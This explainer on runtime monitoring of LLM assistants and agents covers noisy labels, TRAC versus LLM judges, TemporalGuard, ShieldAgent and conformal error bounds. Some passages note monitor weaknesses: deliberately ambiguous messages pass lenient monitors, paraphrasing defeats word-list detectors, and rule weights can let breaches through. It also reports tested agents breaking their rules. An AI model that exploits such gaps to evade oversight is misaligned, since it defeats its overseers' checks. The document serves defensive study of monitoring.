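A developer can also have the monitor wait for more than one label before it acts. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for deriving exactly how many labels are needed. If noise has corrupted at most l steps, the monitor must detect an event k + l times to guarantee that it happened at least k times. For example, if at most two labels are wrong, three turns labelled s prove that the user stated a tolerance at least once.

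With a 1 per cent error rate and independent errors, 32 per cent of 200-turn conversations exceed a limit of two wrong labels. A limit of six would cover more than 99 per cent of all 200-turn conversations, but the user would then have to state a tolerance seven times.

Requiring just two labels reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it gives no certainty. The table assumes that errors are independent and that every proposition has a 1 per cent false-positive rate and a 5 per cent miss rate. In the investment rows, the first recommendation comes at turn 20.

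| Outcome | One label is enough | Two labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Never p", 50 turns, no violation: false alarm | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| "Never p", 50 turns, one violation: alarm | 97% | 37% |
| Investment rule, user never states a tolerance: missed violation | 22% | 7% |
| Investment rule, user states it once before turn 20: false alarm at turn 20 | 4% | 79% |

For the investment rule, the stricter version would flag most recommendations made to users who had stated their risk tolerance clearly but only once. For "never p", it catches a single violation only when a false label happens to supply the extra evidence. That is unacceptable if even one disclosure of an address is serious.

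Requiring a second s label helps less when labelling errors are correlated. If the same habit of speech produces several false s labels, the second label adds little evidence. With a 1 per cent chance of a false label on each turn, the chance of at least two in 20 turns can then be as high as 10 per cent (half of 20 × 1 per cent), compared with 1.7 per cent if the errors are independent.

Two labellers could instead read each message, and the monitor could count s only if both assign it. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but the miss rate roughly doubles, to 9.75 per cent. If both misread the same messages, nothing improves. Ferguson and colleagues prove that two noisy channels together can sometimes give a monitor more information than either alone, but their example combines a channel that reorders steps with one that corrupts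 them. Two language models reading the same text both corrupt labels, possibly the same ones, so that theorem doesn't apply to them.

Asking the user is likely to give more independent evidence than rereading the old message. When the labeller first assigns s, the assistant could ask, "So you could accept a loss of up to 10 per cent?" and treat the answer as the second label. The user then has to answer an extra question, and the labeller can still misread the reply.

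## How accurate the combination is in experiments

The error rates in those calculations were assumed, but Alamdari and colleagues measured real ones. They had language models label each step of an agent's log, passed the labels to TRAC, and compared TRAC's verdicts with those of language models that read the whole log and judged it directly. This direct method, which developers call "LLM-as-a-judge", is the obvious alternative to a monitor because nobody has to write a formula or choose propositions.

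### Trucks, kitchens and thermometers

The logs came from three text-based simulations. Several language models acted as agents in each one. Their instructions gave them a task and a list of rules, and the models sometimes broke the rules.

| Environment | Task | Rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | deliver package 2 before package 1 |
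| TextWorld | cook a meal | 4 | after taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| ScienceWorld | use a thermometer | 5 | measure substance B's temperature before putting B in a box |

The truck problem comes from a planning competition whose organisers had already written rules of this kind. Alamdari and colleagues wrote the rules for the other two environments.

They compared four ways of auditing the same logs:

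- a judge that reads the log and the rules in English
- a judge that also sees one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule
- a judge that sees the examples and the correct labels for every step
- a language model that labels each step, with the resetting version of TRAC computing the verdicts

The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each F1 score is an average over 40 runs.

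The labeller with TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. The judges missed violations and flagged compliant steps, and giving them the correct labels didn't reliably help. Alamdari and colleagues present the F1 scores in a bar chart without printed values, so the order of the methods is clear but the size of the gaps is less clear.

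A small labeller is also much cheaper per call than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has to run on every step, while a judge processes the log once.

### How good the labels were

The paper does print the labelling accuracies, meaning the share of labels that matched those extracted by code:

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks, % | TextWorld, % | ScienceWorld, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77 | 87 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 98 | 98 |
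| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 99 | 99 |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective at labelling. That is fair for ScienceWorld, and for TextWorld excluding Qwen, which made at least six times as many errors there as any other model. It is hard to reconcile with the truck results, where every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong.

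The truck results are also strangely uniform across models. If the models were simply misreading the log, the larger ones should have made fewer mistakes, so the errors probably have a common cause. The cause may be the labelling prompt, which tells the model to check whether an action uses a named item or performs a named act. Some truck rules depend instead on the state of the truck, such as whether loading area a1 is free, and a model can't tell that from an instruction to load a package into area a2. If this is the explanation, a more capable model would do no better with the same prompt, because it would lack the same context. This remains a guess, since the paper doesn't break the errors down by proposition.

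A labeller can also be highly accurate but useless. One of the TextWorld rules is never to drop anything. Suppose an agent drops something at 5 of 100 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm at every step labelled as a drop. The table shows the average result for three imaginary labellers. Each of the last two is as accurate on drops as on other steps.

| Labeller | Real drops flagged | Drops missed | False alarms | F1 |
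|---|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "no" (95% accurate) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% accurate | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.83 |
| 78% accurate | 3.9 | 1.1 | 20.9 | 0.26 |

A labeller that never reports a drop is therefore right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors in IPC-Trucks had been spread evenly, like those in the last row, TRAC would have scored very badly on any rule like this one. TRAC still beat the judges on IPC-Trucks, so either most of the wrong labels had little effect on the verdicts, or the judges were very bad, or some of both. A developer who wants to predict verdicts needs the false-positive rate and the miss rate for each proposition, but Alamdari and colleagues report only the combined figure.

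### What the comparison favours

The verdicts treated as correct in these experiments came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels. This is reasonable if the formulas mean the same as the English rules, because the monitor's calculation is exact. But it favours the combination, because TRAC with a language model as labeller can differ from those verdicts only through its labels, while a judge can also differ in how it interprets the English rule or in which step it identifies as the violation.

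TextWorld's knife rule shows how this can happen. The agent may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps, and a violation counts at the fourth step, not when the agent took the knife. A judge that notices the problem but reports it at the wrong step would apparently be given one false alarm and one miss. The prompt states the rule, so reporting the wrong step is a real failure to follow instructions, but a human auditor would hardly care.

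Resetting may have distorted the reference too, because it erases TRAC's record of earlier events. In the ScienceWorld example, if the label "measured" applied only to the step where the agent measured substance B, TRAC could report a violation when the agent boxed it later. A judge that correctly called that later step compliant would then be marked wrong. The paper lists these rules only in English, so it's unclear how the researchers defined the label.

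A bigger limitation for anyone monitoring a chat assistant is that the propositions in these environments are not vague. They concern packages, knives and doors, and code can read them from the state of the simulation. Nobody had to judge whether a remark like "I'm not much of a gambler" states a tolerance for risk. For safety propositions, 98 per cent may not even be a meaningful target, because *BabelSafe*'s human annotators often disagreed with the benchmark's labels on cases near a policy boundary.

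A more relevant test would use real conversations in which compliance officers had labelled every turn under a written definition. It would use the same model once as a labeller with a monitor and once as a judge, then compare the results of each with the officers' own verdicts on whole conversations. SpecGuard's tests used conversations, but they scored only the final verdicts and used text matchers to produce the labels.

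### Judging order alone

Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges did badly because they reason poorly about order, since they failed even when given the correct labels. The prompt for that test weakens the argument. It permits a judge to use the current action, past actions and the labels for the current step. Read literally, the prompt rules out the labels from earlier steps, which a monitor keeps track of. This doesn't matter for a label such as "package 2 is delivered", which stays true, but it could matter for a label that marks a single event.

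Their second set of experiments used artificial logs of random animals, shapes, colours and numbers, with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". This test is cleaner than the first because the lines leave almost nothing to misread, and because the events are random, a model can't guess that one is likely to follow another, as a payment tends to follow an invoice. The judge only had to say whether the complete log satisfied a rule. Half the logs did, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

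The simple rule was that A must happen and B must happen at some later step. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events. It started from one event and split into two alternatives four times, and every sequence ended with the same event. (One version began with a toucan, followed by a crane or a pelican, and finished with a deer.)

| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
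| gap between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | small models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too; small models fell to chance |
| number of rules, from 1 to 20 | accuracy fell, most clearly for small models | frontier models declined too |
| number of objects described at each step | small models declined; frontier models held steady | frontier models declined too |

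"Frontier" here means the strongest models in the test. Alamdari and colleagues didn't run TRAC on these logs because it would make no mistakes with correct labels.

The results show that the models struggled, but not exactly why. In the gap test, the logs grew longer as the gap widened, so the test can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of log length. In the complex version of the second test, the gap changed along with the number of rules. It was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with twenty. The longer gap could explain some of any drop in accuracy between one rule and five.

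They also checked whether the judges had merely misunderstood the rules. For seven types of rule, they tried informal English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula. No version reliably improved accuracy across models and rules. Misunderstanding is therefore a less likely explanation for the decline, and a developer probably can't fix a judge by pasting the formula into its prompt.

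### How much the exact reasoning adds

The two sets of experiments aren't entirely consistent. Frontier models could follow a simple rule across a gap of 1,000 steps, yet on logs governed by fairly short rules, they did no better as judges than a small labeller with a monitor. The most likely reason is that the judge gave only one verdict per rule in the artificial logs, whereas in the audits it had to find every violation and match each one to the right step, sometimes for 27 rules at once. That leaves more room for mistakes in reasoning and for disagreements over interpretation that the reference verdicts settle in TRAC's favour.

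A strong model that judges the whole transcript may therefore be almost as accurate as a monitor on a six-turn conversation with a single rule, such as the investment rule. Its main difficulty would be the remark at turn 3, which is just as difficult for a labeller. The monitor's advantage should be largest on long agent logs, with many rules, or where the developer can afford only a small model. There the gain does seem to come from exact reasoning about the order of events, because the artificial logs left little else for the judges to get wrong.

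Newer models may narrow the gap. The newest ones in these experiments, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Stronger models in the experiments handled simple rules that weaker ones got wrong, and failed only on complex rules. If that pattern continues, current models would handle harder rules and longer logs before failing, but these results don't show how much longer the logs could be.

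The judges also had no tools. A model that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events, and that program would be a monitor. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) demonstrated a similar approach, in which a language model translates an English rule into past-time LTL and then writes a monitor for the formula in stages, checking its own output at each one. A judge that improved in this way would be using the exact method. It would still have to read the facts from the text, and it could get the formula wrong.

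### Stopping violations before they happen

Alamdari and colleagues also tested whether TRAC could reduce violations while an agent was working. At each step, their program sampled possible continuations of up to three steps and estimated the risk that the agent would break a rule. If the risk was too high, the program intervened in one of three ways:

- it sampled five possible actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations
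- it added the unfulfilled part of the rule to the agent's prompt
- it took the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction was to obey the rules

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each environment and used perfect labels to count violations. Violation rates generally fell, without a significant loss in task performance. At least one method helped in every pairing of model and environment, though with three methods tried, one could look better by chance. The researchers had also picked models weak enough to break the rules fairly often.

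None of these methods guarantees compliance. The program estimates risk from a sample, and the replacement action comes from a language model that can also break the rules. Agent-C, which checks the actual call, is stricter.

### TemporalGuard and the step from text to logic

TemporalGuard is closer to the investment example, because it monitors conversations. Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented it in 2026 in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*, and its code is public. Kekatos and colleagues write in their survey of fact-checking that it treats a conversation as a trace, grounds the messages in propositions, and checks policies written in past-time LTL, a design much like TRAC's. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues add in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that it enforces constraints on the conversation so far, and that its developers also address how to extract temporal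 formulas from text.

TemporalGuard's verdicts depend on that grounding, and neither description gives an error rate for it. Kekatos and colleagues point out that ordinary past-time LTL can't express a limit on the false-positive rate. Each formula is true or false of a single conversation, so an error rate over many conversations has to be measured separately.

Nikolaou and colleagues measured a related step in their system, CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. In that step, a language model reads the user's request and lists what the plan must do. The model fills in templates such as "b is allowed only after a" instead of writing formulas, and ordinary code rejects any unknown tool name and translates the rest into temporal logic. This task differs from labelling turns, but both turn free text into items from a fixed vocabulary.

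The researchers tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 requests from AgentDojo, each with a known solution. All 182 of the model's proposed requirements were well formed and named real tools. When the researchers instead had models write the formulas directly, 182 of GPT-4.1 nano's 655 formulas were valid, compared with 493 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 494. Syntax is therefore hardly a problem any more, at least for the better models.

 

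The model got the content right less often. It listed exactly the right state-changing actions, such as sending a message, for 85 of the 97 requests (87.6 per cent). Also counting answers that correctly treated an action as conditional raises the total to 88 (90.7 per cent). By either measure, the model was right on only 75 per cent of the banking requests.

Nikolaou and colleagues then tested enforcement on 20 hand-built cases, each with one correct plan and one that broke a requirement. The extracted formulas blocked all 20 bad plans and passed all 20 good ones. But for nine of the 97 AgentDojo requests, even on the more generous count, the model had produced valid requirements that didn't match what the user wanted.

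## Verdicts that allow for doubt

The labellers in these experiments had to answer yes or no at every step. Competent readers disagree about how to label a remark such as "I'm not much of a gambler", but the monitor treats the labeller's answer like any other fact. A developer can instead let the labeller report uncertainty and carry it through to the verdict. Some ways of doing this strengthen the guarantee, while others only give a more accurate account of how weak it is.

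### One unknown label

The simplest method lets the labeller answer "unknown". Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, use this value where messages from a distributed system arrive late or never. They combine it with true and false by the rules of Kleene logic:

- "not p" is unknown if p is unknown
- "p and q" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown
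- "p or q" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown

The past-time monitor needs no other change, because it already computes "once" with "or" and "always" with "and". Suppose the labeller answers "unknown" for s at turn 3 of the example conversation and labels everything else correctly:

| Turn | r | s | once s | r implies once s | Rule so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
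| 1 | no | no | no | true | true |
| 2 | no | no | no | true | true |
| 3 | no | unknown | unknown | true | true |
| 4 | yes | no | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | true | unknown |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | true | unknown |

The recommendation at turn 4 complies only if the remark at turn 3 counts, so its verdict is unknown. The recommendation at turn 6 definitely complies, because the clear statement at turn 5 makes "once s" true whether or not the remark at turn 3 counts. The verdict for the whole conversation is still unknown, because "always" covers turn 4 too.

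Without the clear statement at turn 5, "once s" would have stayed unknown, and so would the verdict on every later recommendation. The monitor could not have reported a definite violation in the rest of that conversation, because "once s" could never be false again. Wrongly marking s as true also prevents the monitor from detecting later violations, but it then reports compliance, whereas an unknown verdict shows an auditor that something is unresolved. Doubt about r affects only the verdict on that one message, and has no effect if the user has already stated a tolerance.

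A definite violation also stands when other labels are uncertain. If the assistant had recommended a fund at turn 2, the rule would be false from then on, whatever label turn 3 received.

Basin and colleagues point out that these rules are monotonic, meaning that replacing an unknown with true or false never overturns a definite verdict. This strengthens the guarantee, because a definite verdict now depends only on the definite labels being correct. If a borderline remark has no correct label and is marked unknown, a definite verdict still holds whichever way the firm's head of compliance rules on the remark. But the labeller has to mark the right remarks as unknown. If it labels "My sister says the risk is low" as s instead, the extra value doesn't help.

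For the investment rule, a developer can get the same results from two ordinary monitors. One treats every doubtful s as yes and every doubtful r as no, and the other does the reverse. If both give the same verdict, it is definite. This works because an error in s, or in r, can change the verdict in only one direction.

Kleene's rules can be too cautious when the same uncertain label would satisfy one rule but break another. Suppose a second rule forbids the assistant to ask about risk once the user has stated a tolerance, and at turn 4 the assistant names a fund and also asks about risk. If the remark at turn 3 counts as stating a tolerance, the assistant has broken the second rule, and if it doesn't, the assistant has broken the first. Either way the assistant has broken one of them, but Kleene's rules return "unknown" for each rule and for the two together.

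In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) keep missing inputs as variables and solve the resulting formula. If x stands for "turn 3 states a tolerance", the two rules together become "x and not x", which is false. The engineer can also declare assumptions, such as "no user chooses a risk level before seeing the list of levels". These may determine the values of some variables, but each assumption is another premise that someone has to defend.

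### Unknown is different from undecided

"Undecided" means later turns could still settle the rule. "Unknown" at turn 4 concerns a message the user has already sent, so only more evidence or a ruling about turn 3 can resolve it. Basin and colleagues note that the usual three-valued verdict for unfinished traces assumes the monitor has complete information about what has happened so far.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* separates the two kinds of doubt. Its monitor replaces each proposition with two labels, "known to be true" and "known to be false", so a step with neither label is unknown. This avoids a common mistake in which the program reads a missing label as "no". The monitor has six possible verdicts, and "not r until s" passes through three of them in the example:

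- after turn 2, the rule is open, and later turns could satisfy it, violate it or leave it unknown
- after turn 3, a clear statement could still satisfy it, but nothing can definitely violate it
- after turn 4, it is permanently unknown

An online monitor can use the second of these as a warning. At that point the assistant can still ask about risk before recommending anything, and a clear answer would satisfy the rule, but one turn later no answer from the user can change the verdict.

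### The cost of abstaining

A labeller that labels everything "unknown" never gives a wrong definite label, but the monitor then never gives a useful verdict. A developer therefore has to report both the error rate among definite labels and the share of conversations that end with a definite verdict.

The second figure can fall quickly. Suppose the user never states a tolerance, and the labeller marks s "unknown" on 2 per cent of the user's messages, independently. If the assistant first recommends a fund at turn 20, after ten user messages, the chance that s is unknown on at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. If it first recommends one at turn 100, after 50 user messages, the chance is 64 per cent. In those conversations, the monitor returns "unknown" for a real violation.

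For an audit, the firm can send these cases to a reviewer. If 10 per cent of 100,000 conversations need review and each takes two minutes, that is about 330 hours of reading. A live monitor can't wait for the reviewer. It has to either send the message at turn 4, which has the same effect as reading the doubtful remark generously, or hold it back, which has the same effect as reading it strictly. Unless someone obtains new evidence, such as the user's answer to a direct question, allowing for doubt only moves the forced choice from labelling the remark to deciding whether to send the message.

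That choice also matters for security. If the monitor lets doubtful messages through, an attacker can write ambiguous messages on purpose. If it blocks them, ordinary users who write vaguely get worse service.

### Verdicts that record where they came from

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests both responses to doubt. Its main example is an agent that plans military medical evacuations and must not, for instance, release casualty records to the wrong partner. One monitor checks where data and aircraft may go, another the order and timing of actions, and a third the content of free text.

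Each monitor returns one of four verdicts. From best to worst, they are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The combined verdict is the worst of those returned by the three monitors. "Presumably" means that the judgement came from a heuristic. For example, the system treats a record as certainly sensitive if it carries an explicit classification marking, but only presumes that it is sensitive if it just contains words from a fixed list. Each decision also carries its provenance, a list of the monitors whose findings determined it.

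The four symbols come from an earlier logic in which "presumably" means that a longer trace might change the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues can reuse them because all their rules concern the past or the current state. They acknowledge that a rule such as "the casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility" would reintroduce doubt about the future, and the system would then have to track the two kinds of doubt separately.

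In their designed tests, the system faced nine attacks and nine harmless runs in each of two military settings. When it refused only definite violations and referred presumed ones to an operator, one attack in nine succeeded (11 per cent). When it refused presumed violations too, no attack succeeded and it refused no harmless run. The second setting deliberately mirrors the first, so the difference between the policies comes from a single type of attack. The 11 per cent figure appears to include the referred call as a successful attack, although the operator might have stopped it.

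These tests provide little evidence about the drawbacks of refusing on suspicion. In a larger simulation of 400 missions, the two policies gave identical results because no presumed verdict occurred. Kekatos and colleagues also admit that an attacker can easily evade the word list by paraphrasing. The record then raises no presumption, so the four values don't reveal the error.

The scheme keeps heuristic judgements from passing as exact ones. When the researchers ran the same timing rules on MonPoly, which has only two values, it reported a definite violation for the attack that their system had marked as presumed. An auditor who reads "violated" in the four-valued log knows that the verdict doesn't rest on the word list alone. The scheme doesn't strengthen the guarantee for that verdict, but it lets the auditor tell which verdicts have it.

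The investment firm would gain less. If savers enter their tolerance in a form, the monitor can report definite compliance for every later recommendation. But r still comes from reading the assistant's messages, so every violation the monitor reports in the chat would be presumed.

### Monitoring what an agent believes

A labeller may also have degrees of doubt. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, a 2026 symposium paper, replace each yes-or-no label with an opinion made of three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If m observations support a proposition and n contradict it, with the usual settings the opinion is

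belief = m / (m + n + 2), disbelief = n / (m + n + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (m + n + 2).

Suppose 98 compliance officers read the gambler remark and split evenly. The opinion is 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty. If nobody has read it, the opinion is 0, 0 and 1. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely to begin with, a single score would be 0.5 in both cases, which would hide whether the officers disagreed about the remark or had never read it.

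The monitor then merges the opinions from successive steps and compares the result with a threshold. It can merge them in several ways, and the choice can reverse the verdict. In one artificial trace, belief that a situation was safe stayed high, dropped briefly and recovered. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule "always safe" was satisfied under two merging methods and refuted under a third. Herd and colleagues intend this, because they regard the merging method as part of the rule and want users to choose how much a brief lapse matters.

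The two tolerant methods change what "always" means, because strong evidence from the rest of the trace can outweigh one bad step. That is reasonable if the bad step was probably a sensor error, but not if the rule forbids even one early recommendation. The language also has no "until" and no past-time operators, so the labeller, rather than the formula, would have to determine whether the user had already stated a tolerance. The verdict is exact only as a description of how the recorded beliefs changed. Herd and colleagues tested the method only on artificial traces, so it is not yet known how closely such verdicts match real events.

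### Why combined scores are not probabilities

Many developers prefer the labeller to give each proposition a score between 0 and 1. The monitor must then combine these scores. A common method is to take the minimum for "and" and "always", and the maximum for "or" and "once". Another is to multiply the scores for "and", which treats the events as independent.

Neither result is a probability in general, because correlation matters here as it does for false alarms. If each of 50 turns has a 99 per cent chance of complying with a rule, the chance that all 50 comply can be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent. The product, 0.99⁵⁰, gives 60.5 per cent, which is correct only if the turns are independent. The minimum of the scores gives 99 per cent, the top of that range. For "once", the maximum instead gives the lowest possible chance. If three remarks each have a 30 per cent chance of being a statement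 of tolerance, the maximum is 30 per cent, but the chance that at least one is could be as high as 90 per cent.

The product can be badly wrong even when the labelling errors are independent. Suppose the remark at turn 3 has a 60 per cent chance of counting, the user says nothing else about risk, and the assistant then makes ten recommendations. Each recommendation has a 60 per cent chance of complying, and multiplying the ten chances gives 0.6 per cent. But the true chance that all ten comply is 60 per cent, because they depend on the same remark and so either all comply or none do.

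A developer can avoid this double counting by tracking the probability of each monitor state instead of multiplying verdicts. After turn 3, the stored bit is "yes" with probability 0.6. The first recommendation moves the other 0.4 into a "violated" state, and later recommendations don't change these probabilities. This calculation still assumes that the labels at different turns are independent.

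The developer could also report the whole range, which requires no such assumption. The range is guaranteed to contain the true probability if each score is a correct probability, but a language model's stated confidence may not be. The range also soon becomes too wide to be useful. At 100 turns with a 99 per cent chance each, it runs from 0 to 99 per cent.

### ShieldAgent's weighted rules

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses probability differently. It describes a system, ShieldAgent, that checks the actions of agents that operate websites. A language model extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents, and training gives each rule a weight. For each proposed action, ShieldAgent uses search tools and classifiers to label the relevant propositions true or false, then checks the rules.

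ShieldAgent compares taking an action with not taking it, keeping all other labels fixed. Each option's score is e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies, and dividing the score by a constant gives a probability. ShieldAgent allows the action if the probability of taking it minus the probability of not taking it is at least a threshold that the user sets.

One of its rules forbids deleting confidential data without the user's authorisation. Suppose the labels say that the data are confidential and the user has not authorised the deletion, and that the two options differ only on this rule. Deleting scores 1 and not deleting scores e^w, where w is the rule's weight. If the two probabilities add up to one, these are the results for two illustrative weights:

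| Weight of the rule | Delete | Don't delete | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 88% | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | −0.24 |

With a threshold of −0.3, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion in the first case and allows it in the second, although the labels show the same breach in both. The 38 per cent comes entirely from the weight. It is not the chance that the labeller misread the authorisation, since the labels are still yes or no. Chen and colleagues introduced weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate or matter less than others. That concern is reasonable, but with weights, a breach on the labels no longer guarantees an alarm.

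Chen and colleagues also include rules about how facts fit together, such as "private data count as restricted data", partly to compensate for wrong labels. But in the published comparison, a rule that doesn't mention the action adds the same weight to both options, so it can't change which one scores higher.

ShieldAgent still performed well as a classifier. On its own benchmark, where half of the recorded runs were unsafe, it classified 90.4 per cent of runs correctly under one kind of attack and 91.7 per cent under another, with false-alarm rates of 5.6 and 4.0 per cent. A simpler method, which asked GPT-4o about each rule in turn and raised an alarm if it found any rule broken, was about 82 per cent accurate, with false-alarm rates of 18.1 and 15.0 per cent. The weights may explain part of the improvement, since without them, wrongly judging a single rule broken triggers an alarm. But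 ShieldAgent also had specialised classifiers and stored procedures that the simpler method lacked.

When Chen and colleagues attached ShieldAgent to a working web agent, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a maps site and from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab, a platform for software projects. The agent still broke a policy in almost half of its successful GitLab tasks.

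## Statistical bounds on the monitor's errors

TRAC's soundness theorem assumes perfect labels, but a developer can replace that assumption with a measured bound. Call the labelling errors in a conversation verdict-changing if they give the formula a different verdict from the one it has on the correct labels. If the chance of verdict-changing errors in a conversation is at most e, then a sound monitor's verdict is wrong about the conversation with a chance of at most e. The proof takes two lines:

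- A sound monitor's verdict is right for the labels it received, so it can be wrong about the conversation only if the correct labels give a different verdict.
- Every wrong verdict therefore comes with verdict-changing errors, and the chance of those is at most e.

"Correct" again means correct by a stated standard, such as the firm's written definition. The bound also covers missed violations only if the monitor reports every violation that its labels establish. The past-time monitor for the investment rule does this, but TRAC may not, because it sometimes stays undecided.

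The proof is short because the only hard part is establishing e. A single value of e can be misleading. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of conversations. The developer therefore needs one bound for conversations that comply with the rule and another for conversations that break it, and the proof works for each group separately.

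### Testing turns or whole conversations

Suppose the firm monitors the rule "never p" and wants false alarms in at most 1 per cent of compliant 200-turn conversations. If labelling errors are independent, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.005 per cent per turn. The firm could test this by checking a sample of labelled turns. If the true rate were a, the chance of finding no errors in n turns would be (1 − a)ⁿ. Once this is below 5 per cent, an error-free sample lets the firm rule out a rate of a or more with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.005 per cent or more takes about 60,000 turns with no errors.

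The firm could instead test whole conversations, comparing the monitor's verdict on each one with a reviewer's. By the same formula, bounding the error rate at 1 per cent requires 299 conversations, all with the right verdict.

This saves less work than it seems to, since the reviewer may have to read all 59,800 turns in 299 conversations of 200 turns each. The main advantage is that the firm doesn't have to assume anything about how errors cluster within a conversation, because each conversation counts only once. The test of turns works only if the sampled turns are independent. If 60,000 turns come from 300 conversations and the labeller tends to err repeatedly in the same ones, they amount to far fewer than 60,000 separate tests. To avoid this, the firm would have to take each turn from a different conversation.

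The firm must also fix the sample size in advance. It needs 473 conversations to allow for one wrong verdict and 628 to allow for two. If it starts with 299, finds an error and continues to 473, it has given itself two chances to pass, and its confidence is below 95 per cent. Testing several labellers causes the same problem. A labeller that causes false alarms in 1 per cent of conversations still passes the test of 299 about 5 per cent of the time. If the firm tries 20 such labellers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

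To bound missed violations, the firm needs 299 conversations that break the rule, and the monitor has to catch every one. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, the firm would have to search about 299,000 conversations without relying on the monitor. A limit of 5 per cent on missed violations would still require 59 violations, or about 59,000 conversations. The firm could write violating conversations itself, but the bound would then apply only to conversations like those it wrote.

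### Choosing a threshold by conformal prediction

A labeller that answers only yes or no either passes this test or fails it. If the labeller gives scores, the developer can choose a threshold that meets the required limit. Conformal prediction is a standard method for this, and Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to temporal-logic monitoring. For false alarms, it works like this:

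1. **Score.** Give each conversation one number that is high when the conversation looks like a violation, such as the highest score of any turn.
2. **Calibration set.** Collect k compliant conversations and compute their scores.
3. **Threshold.** To limit false alarms to a share δ, sort the scores and take the pth smallest, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. **Guarantee.** The score of a new compliant conversation exceeds the threshold with a chance of at most δ.

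With 99 conversations and a limit of 1 per cent, p is 99, so the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new conversation could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. Each of the 100 conversations is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the threshold and raising an alarm (ties can only lower this chance). The guarantee holds even for a useless labeller, because the argument doesn't depend on what the scores mean.

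Conformal risk control extends the method from the chance of exceeding a threshold to the average of any loss that only rises, or only falls, as the threshold moves. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to choose the most sensitive threshold at which

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit,

where n is the number of safe conversations in the set. With 999 such conversations and a limit of 1 per cent, the threshold may cause up to nine false alarms in calibration. The added 1 allows for the new conversation being a false alarm too.

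The firm needed 299 conversations for the earlier test but only 99 here, because this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. The firm draws only one set, and with 99 conversations there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the chosen threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent because the rate is often well below that. With 299 conversations and the highest score as the threshold, the chance of exceeding 1 per cent falls to 5 per cent. An auditor assessing one particular monitor would want this stronger bound.

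A developer can also limit missed violations by calibrating on conversations known to contain violations and choosing the least sensitive threshold that meets the limit. Schirmer and colleagues did this for incorrect solutions to mathematical problems and kept the miss rate within its limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when they allowed few misses. One threshold generally can't meet limits on both misses and false alarms unless the scores separate conversations with violations from those without them well. A developer could set two thresholds, one for each limit, and have the monitor return "unknown" for scores between them.

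### CRC Monitor and e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm as soon as one step's safety score falls below a threshold. It has two versions, one with the average guarantee and one with the stronger guarantee. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a newsletter article, calls the first version CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a more complex alternative that uses the whole history of scores. After each step, the program divides the probability of the scores so far in a run that ends badly by their probability in a run that ends well. In runs that end well, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the ratio has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 in such a run, however long the run lasts.

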